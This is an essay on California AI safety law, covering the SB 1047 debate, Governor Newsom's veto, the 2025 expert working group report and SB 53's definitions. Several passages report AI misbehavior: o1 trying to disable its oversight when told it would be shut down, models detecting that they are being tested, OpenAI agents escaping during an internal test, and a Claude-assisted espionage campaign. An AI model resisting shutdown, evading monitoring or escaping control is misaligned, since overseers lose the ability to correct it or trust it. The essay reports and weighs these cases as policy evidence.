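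The professors had a better reply to complaints about cost. They noted that large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily. The law would therefore have added little to those companies' costs, but r would also have been small for them, because they would have reduced the risk anyway. The law would have mattered most for developers that broke their promises or had never made any, and those developers would have faced the largest new costs.

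The committee relied on a different argument by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Scharre warned that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late" because AI advances faster than governments make policy, nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and each new ability soon spreads to more people.

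Scharre supported the last reason with cost projections. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold, would cost about $155 million in 2024. Better chips and more efficient methods would let a developer train an equally capable model for about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. If regulators didn't learn until 2028 that such models were dangerous, far more people would be able to build one by then. And if a company had already published the weights, no law could get them back, whereas a legislature can repeal a law that proves unnecessary.

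Acting early would have gained California time, but the same projections suggest that SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost would soon have excluded the cheaper models that worried Scharre.

The best objection to the argument is that early regulators know the least. CNAS admitted that the risks of models trained with 10^26 operations were "entirely unknown" at the time, and that later regulators should know more. The federal government had chosen the same threshold for its reporting rules because it exceeded the training compute of any publicly known model, not because anyone had found a danger there. Repealing a law also would not restore the research that companies abandoned while it was in force.

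Scharre's argument is also more convincing against waiting for a disaster than against waiting for better evidence. Better evidence can come before a disaster, from tests that find a dangerous ability or incidents that do little damage. Both had occurred by late 2026, before any known critical harm. Scharre could answer that a legislature needs time to act on a warning. SB 1047 took almost seven months to pass, and its audits would not have started until 2026.

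### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows the probability of a harm, the result may depend on who bears the burden of proof. The Senate committee quoted the advocacy group TechEquity, which wanted developers to show that their tools "do not create harm". Narayanan and Kapoor placed the burden on people who want restrictions, asking them to justify their risk estimates. Applied strictly, either rule decides the dispute in advance, because developers can't prove that a general-purpose model will never cause harm and legislators can't prove the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

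The business coalition had called the bill an application of the precautionary principle. The mild form of this principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for putting off affordable precautions, while the strict form requires an activity to wait until somebody shows that it is safe. The professors' call for "common-sense precautions" fit the mild form. The 2023 open letter asking for a pause came close to the strict form, because its signers wanted companies to develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive.

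SB 1047 moved toward the mild version when the legislature adopted the "reasonable care" standard. The Attorney General would have had to show in court that a developer had been careless, though the developer would still have had to run tests and keep records. This was a sensible division of the work, because the company, not the state, has the model, and producing evidence is a much lighter duty than proving safety.

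### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Bengio and colleagues compared AI with aircraft, which government and industry had worked together to make safe. Aviation regulators set limits for accidents that have not happened. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an American standard under which failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. At that limit, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have one such failure per century on average.

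On 27 August 2024, the day before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, the US aviation regulator published new rules for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. *System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) aimed to reduce the risk from new technology as well as from the kinds of accidents that had already occurred. So a regulator can act before a new system has caused a crash. But aviation engineers can measure how often parts fail and combine the results, while nobody can measure in the same way how often terrorists will try to use an AI model or whether they will succeed.

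Nuclear regulators face a harder problem because serious accidents are rare. British regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between the two, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule favors safety more than the simple calculation does, because an operator may have to pay for a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

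The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that, for someone living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. It first proposed the goal in February 1982, almost three years after the Three Mile Island accident, and adopted it as a policy statement rather than a regulation, though it influenced later rules. According to the chronology in *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021), the agency did not issue its statement on using probability calculations more widely until 1995.

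Nuclear reactors had been running since the 1940s, and the United States regulated them for decades before it settled on an acceptable level of risk. This is a useful precedent for supporters of SB 1047, who had no reliable probability of harm either. But the comparison is imperfect, because engineers knew fairly well what a reactor accident would involve, while a general-purpose model could cause harm in many unrelated ways.

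Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the main basis for deciding whether a company could release a model. They recommended setting a limit on acceptable risk, using it to help choose which model abilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then relying mainly on tests for those abilities. They would use computing power only to identify models that needed a closer look. SB 1047 had a similar structure but did not set a number for "unreasonable" risk. A number would have made the duty clearer, though Koessler and colleagues warned that it would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

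AI companies have been slow to adopt such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that they still mostly used thresholds based on what a model can do, which show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. Many also judged a model by its marginal risk but used different baselines, so two companies could judge equally dangerous models differently.

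## Governor Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. Two-thirds of each house could have overridden him, but the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that threshold. An override would also have been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Any new bill would therefore have to meet his objections.

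### The veto message

In a three-page message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve". He wanted safety protocols, guardrails set up in advance and severe penalties for bad actors. OpenAI and Lofgren had urged the state to leave the matter to the federal government, but Newsom thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

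Newsom made three main objections. The bill selected models by their size and cost, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. It applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. And it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He added more briefly that it might curtail innovation.

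Much of Newsom's vocabulary matched the opponents'. Lofgren had told Wiener in August that she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same phrase to describe what the federal AI Safety Institute was working on. He wrote that the AI bills he had signed dealt with "specific, known risks", and that the state had to protect people from "actual threats". Taken alone, these phrases resemble the speculative-harm objection, but the message does not contain the words "hypothetical", "speculative" or "existential", and his conclusion was closer to Wiener's than to that of the opponents who denied the danger. He accepted that the state should act before a disaster and asked for evidence of where the technology was heading, but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

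Newsom also did not clearly separate known risks from those SB 1047 addressed. He counted threats to critical infrastructure among the "current" risks, though cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were the second of the bill's four critical harms. On the day of the veto, he also signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI might threaten that infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. The office was already studying the energy supply with frontier AI companies, and Newsom ordered it to study water next and then communications, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). He is unlikely to have ordered these studies if he thought the danger was fictional, but he could consistently sign SB 896 and veto SB 1047, because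 a state needs less evidence to study a danger than to impose duties on companies because of it.

### What Newsom said before the decision

Newsom had heard the objection to regulating models by size months earlier. In May 2024, at a generative AI summit in San Francisco, he moderated a discussion between Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, who heads UC Berkeley's college of computing. Li described a bill that would regulate models by their size and worried that it would hurt smaller developers while protecting the big ones, according to Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*. She also called a human extinction-level crisis more science fiction than reality. That went further than her August article, but it was about extinction, not the attacks the bill covered.

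Newsom told the summit that he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries". He warned that California could put itself in peril if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object". CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* later cited this remark in arguing against SB 1047. CALÓ News reported that Newsom also said it was important to respond when AI developers themselves asked for oversight.

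Newsom made his fullest comments on 17 September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference, while the bill was on his desk. He said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). This is the closest he came in public to the objection that the harms were speculative, though the wording is Bloomberg's paraphrase. He worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry, a phrase that the organizers of the *Open Letter* asking for a veto had also used. He said that California dominated AI, "and I don't want to lose that". He called some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical".

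In the same conversation he said he felt a deep responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which even its strongest promoters shared. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he had just listened backstage to two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign. He told the newspaper that SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill whose outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but it does not sound as if he was waiting for a particular piece of evidence.

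### Lobbying and guesses about motive

Both sides lobbied the governor's office heavily during the month he had to decide, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, an NPR report, lists Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta among those who lobbied against the bill. In a Politico article reproduced in the blog meetrajeshwar's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte reported that opponents had hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. They also listed the investor Ron Conway as an opponent. Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener, and was one of several technology figures who had each given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall.

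The amount spent on the bill is harder to establish. The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state from January to June 2024, but that sum also covered dozens of other policies, and the period ended before SB 1047 reached Newsom.

More than 125 actors, directors and musicians urged Newsom in a letter to sign the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. During Dreamforce, Wiener held an online press conference with youth groups, doctors and the National Organization for Women. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down".

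Many of the bill's supporters thought Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, suggested that he was worried about the industry, had given in to lobbying or was thinking of a presidential campaign. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* asserted that he had given in to donors. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that offending technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for president. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a milder explanation. He said few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effects, so a veto might have seemed safer when many in the industry were calling the bill dangerous.

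Reporters documented who had access to Newsom, but their accounts do not show that a call or a donation changed his decision. He sometimes defied the industry. That same year he signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for minors over the objections of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor rejected the idea that he had to be either a friend or an enemy of the technology industry.

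Newsom's own remarks are better evidence of his reasons than guesses about them. He talked at length about California's lead in AI at Dreamforce, but his veto message covered the harm to innovation in only part of a sentence. Competitiveness probably mattered more to him than the message suggests.

### Smaller models

Newsom was right that a small model could be dangerous, particularly one built for biology. Paul Scharre's cost projections also suggested that capable models would soon be much cheaper to train.

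SB 1047's $100 million minimum would have excluded most such models, except those made by fine-tuning a covered one. According to *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, no existing model had reached the threshold at the time of the veto, though some experts expected one to do so within a year. Had the bill become law, a voter who believed that it had made AI safe would have been badly mistaken.

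If the bill left out dangerous small models, the legislature could have added them later, so the omission doesn't show that no law was better than this one. Like the warnings about large models, Newsom's prediction that dangerous small ones "may emerge" was about something nobody had yet observed, so it was no better founded.

Covering small models would also have worsened the problem Newsom had raised at Dreamforce. The $100 million minimum existed largely to spare start-ups, and without it the bill would have covered far more companies. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill, and the journalist Kelsey Piper doubted that anyone in California believed his explanation.

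On a more charitable reading, Newsom may have wanted the state to select models by how dangerous they were, which would exempt harmless large models and catch dangerous small ones. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and a state cannot test every model. Training cost is a crude but early way to choose which ones to test. New capabilities also tend to appear first in the most expensive models, so testing those would give some warning of what cheaper ones will be able to do later.

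### Regulation by use

Newsom's second objection fits many kinds of AI well. A small model that handles a hospital's medical records needs closer attention than a huge one that answers questions about refunds. CalChamber wanted the state to focus on how AI is used generally, by banning certain applications and punishing bad actors instead of regulating models.

Regulating software by the setting where it is used works best when the software has a narrow purpose. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) distinguishes frontier models from automated decision systems, which are relatively simple tools that make predictions to guide decisions in a specific setting. A regulator can list the settings where these tools matter, such as hiring or lending, and write rules for each.

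A general-purpose model can be used in many settings. It might help one person write a cover letter and another plan an attack on a water system, and the attacker would not register that use as high-risk. Like the federal weapons bans that a16z cited, a law against the attack would punish the attacker only afterwards, whereas the developer can act before release. Rules on how AI is used could still prevent some accidents, for example by requiring a power company to keep a person in charge of any AI that runs its grid. But they would have done little about deliberate misuse, which was the subject of the first two critical harms.

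Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This is partly true, since the developer of a covered model had the same duties whether customers used it for engineering or for writing poems. But the duties applied to the model, not to each function. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the bill as requiring "basic risk assessments" before a developer used or released a powerful model. A shop that used the finished model to answer customers would have had no duties under the bill.

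Regulating AI by use can easily become the heavier burden, because it reaches everyone who uses AI, not just a handful of developers. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, warned about this after the veto. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he pointed out that one of Newsom's executive orders already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

Wiener mocked the veto message for claiming that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two complaints are compatible, because a threshold based on size can both cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But Newsom named no better way to tell them apart.

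### The "empirical trajectory analysis"

Newsom did not explain this phrase in the message. His office's announcement that day added only that outside experts would develop such an analysis for "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". The analysis would therefore cover the capabilities of the largest models, the same models he had faulted the bill for singling out.

A useful analysis would presumably start by running the same dangerous-capability tests on successive generations of models. It would compare what people can do with and without each model, relate the results to computing power and cost, and estimate when models might pass some danger point. It would also track how long cheaper models take to catch up. The analysts would have to say how uncertain their findings were, since a trend in test scores can stop or speed up.

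Someone could have written a rough version of the analysis in 2024 from the RAND and OpenAI trials, Scharre's cost projections and the higher risk rating OpenAI had just given o1. But two trials and a change in one company's rating are very few data points for a trend. Even a careful analysis might have wrongly reassured Newsom, since most forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match expert virologists years later than it did.

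Wiener had no such analysis either. In a statement on the veto published by his office, he appealed to authority, saying that "leading AI minds" had crafted the bill and that it was "patently absurd" to imply it lacked an empirical basis. A stronger reply would have been that Newsom vetoed the bill for lacking a kind of evidence that its testing and reporting requirements would have helped produce. Newsom could have answered that a state can require companies to disclose their test results without also exposing them to lawsuits over whether they took reasonable care, and SB 53 later moved in that direction.

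### Reactions

Wiener called the veto a "setback" that left the companies with no binding restrictions, but said he was glad Newsom agreed that the risks were real. He also complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while he could still amend the bill. He told KQED that he had met with Andreessen Horowitz, large technology companies and Stanford professors who opposed the bill, but that Newsom's staff had not engaged with his office.

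The three sponsors reacted differently. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble," saying experts thought catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of a "deep pocketed" industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said AI might soon cause dangers also listed in the pollsters' question, such as a disrupted financial system and biological weapons.

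Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and be "fit for purpose", according to House Science Committee Democrats. She preferred to leave the issue to the federal government, but Newsom did not support that position in his veto message. Pelosi thanked Newsom online within an hour of the veto.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the two sides mostly shared the same goals but disagreed about how likely and how near the harms were. They wanted opponents of regulation to state how severe, likely and imminent they expected the harms to be, and supporters to state how much of a burden they would place on developers to prevent them. They also pointed out that American law already requires developers to take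 reasonable care that their products do not hurt people. Without the bill, companies would still face lawsuits after a disaster, but they would have to guess beforehand what a court might expect.

Other commentators cared less about the likelihood of disaster. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, liked the bill's testing requirement but was disappointed that it did not address civil rights or AI in the workplace, CALÓ News reported. Gary Marcus told KQED that the amendments had left the bill mainly symbolic, and that the veto signaled to Silicon Valley that it would not have to fix the chaos it caused.

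### The advisers

Newsom named Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to help lead the work on new guardrails. Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment, where Kohler and Klaus work. Newsom had interviewed Li and Chayes on stage in May.

Li's appointment angered the bill's supporters because she had campaigned against it and had her own start-up. Olle called it "ironic" to put outspoken critics of the bill in charge of designing safeguards. Li replied that it would be just as ironic to design them without the experts who were building AI. She added that if she had a conflict of interest, so did the big technology companies that had long had the largest say. Her reply supports including her, but she would still have a conflict of interest.

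Accounts of the May summit do not report Chayes taking a public position on SB 1047, but she favored open development. GovTech quoted her as saying that the answer to many of AI's risks was "putting it out there" and testing it heavily as a community. That approach works better for faults that users can find and fix than for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. When Newsom announced the group, Cuéllar wrote of "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment", and Li called for reliance on scientific evidence. The group delivered its final report, which offered a framework for "workable guardrails", on 17 June 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

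## The 2025 report by the state's expert group

Li, Chayes and Cuéllar led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft of its report on 18 March 2025. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), the group's task was to produce a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, which Newsom had found missing from SB 1047.

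The group did not fully deliver that analysis. In the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, dated 17 June, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) ran no tests of their own and made no forecast. They relied mainly on an international review by 96 experts, led by Bengio. Each year, developers were using about four times as much computing power as the year before to train the leading models. Experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there was some evidence for each view. The group responded to the veto by recommending laws that would make companies produce better evidence.

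Li had opposed SB 1047, and one of the two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had co-written the paper on open models that Lofgren cited against it. The draft's reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had urged Newsom to sign the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against basing policy on estimates of existential risk. The group wrote that it was not arguing for or against any particular legislation. Still, supporters of regulation could now cite a prominent opponent of SB 1047 who thought catastrophic risk deserved some legal response.

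### What the group counted as evidence

Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted to see actual harm before the state acted. Bommasani and colleagues also accepted evidence from modeling and simulation, comparisons with earlier technologies, and tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. In one such test, researchers gave OpenAI's o1 information indicating that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and it tried to disable its oversight 5 percent of the time. The group thought such results probably showed no immediate risk but might be an early sign of later harm.

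The expert group argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The example makes the group's case look stronger than it is, because physicists had a theory that predicted the explosion and AI forecasters have no comparable theory, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out.

The group admitted that the science of testing AI was immature, and gave this as a reason to interpret evidence broadly. Weak evidence is a poor reason to ban a model but a fairly good reason to make its developer publish better tests. This is one reply to a skeptic, who could object that the group's approach is backwards because it makes the standard easier to meet when the science is worse.

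Following the international review, the group found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. It called the evidence "unclear but growing" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are close to the first three critical harms in SB 1047. It advised legislators to focus on marginal risk. Lofgren had described the evidence similarly in 2024, but wanted further study before the state imposed any duties.

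The group gave no probability estimate for any of these harms and wrote only that experts disagreed. Some expected society-wide harm within months, while others thought it was decades away. The group wrote that inaction would be extremely harmful if "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks" were right, but without a probability, that doesn't help policymakers decide how much to spend on prevention.

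In the draft, the same sentence referred to "those who speculate about the most extreme risks", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). The new wording is more respectful of people who fear those risks, but the argument is the same.

The group also made more substantial changes, adding several paragraphs of new evidence, mostly from the companies' own reports. Google thought it possible that within months a later version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could cut the cost of a major cyberattack tenfold. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had helped users look for sources of nuclear-grade uranium. Models could also often detect that someone was testing them, so tests might underestimate the harm models would do in real use. The group concluded that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since March.

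The final version also has more on the relationship between state and federal law, on companies' internal use of their models and on whistleblowers who are not employees. The group added a discussion of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. It thought courts were more likely to uphold a duty to disclose plain facts than one to disclose subjective judgments. That could matter for catastrophic risk, because a company's assessment of its model's danger may be partly subjective.

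### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

The group used the history of tobacco to argue that companies may know about a danger long before they admit it. Independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research found the same link. The companies stressed uncertainty in public, and one executive called doubt "our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The group concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know and that outsiders should check it.

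So far, AI companies have behaved differently from tobacco companies, which denied a danger that was already killing their customers. The heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of disasters that have not happened. Some commenters on the draft made a similar point, and the group wrote that it did not mean to equate the two industries' motives. The case for disclosure is stronger for AI in one respect, because nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission, whereas doctors could study smokers without the tobacco industry's help.

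The history of oil companies is more relevant to a harm that is mostly in the future. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The group concluded that a forecast can be good evidence and that independent experts should have examined what the companies knew.

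The climate forecasts are the group's best example against the speculative-harm objection, because people who dismissed them turned out to be wrong. But those forecasts, like the prediction of a nuclear explosion, rested on well-understood physics. The group also cited a British government review, which estimated that unchecked climate change would cost 5 to 20 percent of economic output a year and that action would cost about 1 percent. The group did not attempt a similar comparison for AI.

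In the case of the early internet, the danger was public, since researchers had published warnings about weak computer security by 1976. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the internet became a commercial network. The group concluded that early design choices last and that the chance to build in safety can pass.

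The internet example supports acting early more than it supports disclosure, since the published warnings had not led to the necessary reforms. AI models are also easier to replace than the internet's basic design, unless a company has published their weights. The group was careless with its figures for the cost of the missed opportunity. It wrote that poor security cost the United States "millions of dollars" a year, then put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

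In all three cases, the people who warned of danger were right. The group discussed no warnings that proved wrong, which a fair test of early warnings would also have to include. Its cases show how much harm ignoring a correct warning can do, but they don't show how to tell in advance which warnings are correct.

The group gave pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as shorter examples of regulation that had worked. The federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and its road safety agency estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year. But regulators could count crash deaths, and they made car companies install the belts, which is a stronger measure than the disclosure rules at the center of the group's recommendations.

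### Making companies produce the evidence

If companies hold most of the evidence, a legislature that waits for it lets those companies decide when the public learns of a danger. The group therefore recommended "evidence-generating" policy, meaning laws that make companies and others collect and share information about risks. Stephen Casper and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in February 2025. They wrote that governments that want AI policy to rest on evidence should first aim to help people identify and study the risks.

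This helps resolve the dispute over SB 1047, because a duty to report is justified at a lower chance of disaster than a duty to withhold a model. But a report prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

The group began by proposing that developers publish information about how they obtained their training data, assessed and reduced risks, protected their weights and tested models before release. It also called for more information about how people used the models afterwards. An index that Bommasani had helped create gave the major developers average scores of 47 percent for openness about risks, 31 percent for safeguards and 15 percent for their models' effects on society. The group expected disclosure to cost little because companies already collected much of this information for their own use.

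Outsiders would then check the companies' claims. The group preferred assessors with no contract with the developer, because they would be more independent and thousands of researchers were willing to do the work. Many companies' terms of service let them ban people who look for safety flaws, or even take legal action against them, so the group supported a "safe harbor" to protect good-faith research. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, noted that the draft left out independent tests before a model's release. In the final version, the expert group wanted companies to disclose how much time and access they gave such testers, but it did not clearly call for requiring companies to let them in.

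Employees can sometimes tell when a company's published account is wrong. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports than most whistleblower laws do, because a company can violate its own safety policy without breaking any law. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect people who disclose risks to public safety even if the company has violated neither the law nor its own policy.

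Some problems appear only after release, so the group proposed a state system for reporting harmful incidents, similar to those for aircraft and vaccines. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to. The list of reportable events would start short, so that serious reports did not get lost among trivial ones, and the state could expand it later. The group acknowledged that the state would need staff to investigate the reports, and that companies often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it.

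The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 exposed a gap in this plan. The group had designed its reporting system mainly for models already in use, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. OpenAI told European regulators about the incident, but recent assessments suggest American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

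Legislators would also have to decide which developers the rules covered. The group considered four kinds of threshold:

- the size of the company, such as its number of employees
- the cost of the model, including the computing power used to train it
- the model's results on tests for dangerous abilities
- the model's reach, such as its number of users

The group rejected company size as a threshold because a fairly small firm, such as China's DeepSeek, can build an influential model. Test results more directly reflect the danger a legislature cares about, but they are available only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Like Newsom, the group objected to relying on computing power alone, but it thought computing power might still be useful as a first filter.

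### Too weak or too early

Under a disclosure law, a developer could publish an honest account of poor safeguards and still release a model that SB 1047 would have kept off the market. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that transparency does not guarantee accountability or repair harm. They hoped governments, journalists and researchers would act on what companies disclosed.

The Center for Democracy & Technology liked the draft but warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies make disclosures that take little effort and change nothing. It wanted developers to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat their tests, since a rating such as "low" or "medium" is of little use by itself. A company that must publish its test results but can choose its tests may have a reason to test less. The center thought companies would be reluctant to skip important tests if they had to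 admit it publicly. That is plausible, though less so for a company that doesn't depend on its reputation.

Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, two of the LawAI commenters, called it a "risky bet" to shield companies from liability before anyone knew how large the risks were or how to control them. In the final version of its report, the expert group clarified that its safe harbor was for outside researchers, not AI companies.

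Critics on the other side argued that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized in July. They had a point, because the group recommended new legal duties even though it called the evidence on catastrophic risks inconclusive. Some commenters on the draft also doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI and feared that its efforts would backfire. But these objections are weaker against disclosure than they were against SB 1047. If the risks are small, good published tests would help to show it, and some of the same information would help with scams and abuse images, which are widely accepted as real problems.

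Because the group had endorsed no bill, people on both sides of the SB 1047 fight could welcome its work. SiliconANGLE reported that Dean Ball called the draft a "promising step". Wiener said it showed that policymakers must "act with haste" to reduce "foreseeable risks", according to MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance*. He had already introduced a placeholder bill on AI safety, and he used the group's recommendations to turn it into SB 53.

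## SB 53 and the move to disclosure

SB 53, Wiener's second AI safety bill, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Since January 2026, large AI developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents to the state. The law leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How the bill grew and shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. In April, the bill contained only whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that some safety advocates were disappointed that it lacked SB 1047's reporting and auditing rules. The Senate passed this version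 37–0 in May. Wiener added disclosure rules only in July, after the expert group's final report, so the Senate vote is not evidence of what senators thought of them.

The bill was strictest that month, when Wiener agreed to the changes set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Independent auditors would have checked the companies every year from 2030, which gave the young auditing industry time to grow. A company would also have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds.

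Both duties were gone by September. Wiener made other changes in response to opponents, according to a second analysis titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September. He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Instead of publishing their assessments of models they used internally, companies would send the state confidential summaries.

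It is hard to say who obtained which change. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, supporters attribute the last amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener could not recall the details of the late changes when a reporter asked, and that a spokesperson declined to name the people involved. The governor's staff clearly took part, since Wiener, who had complained in 2024 that they would not engage with him, this time thanked them for helping refine the bill.

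The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September. FastDemocracy lists 59 members in favor, eleven more than had voted for SB 1047.

### Which companies and harms the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. The count includes any later training by the developer. Unlike SB 1047, the law sets no minimum cost, so models will not fall outside it as computing gets cheaper.

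Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would therefore be exempt from most of the duties. The expert group had advised against thresholds based on company size.

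The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

1. Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
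2. Carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

As in SB 1047, a risk does not count if it comes from information already available elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

In an important change from SB 1047, SB 53 covers only cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight. The earlier bill covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude might have fallen outside SB 53's definition even if it had caused over a billion dollars of damage, because people stepped in at a few decision points.

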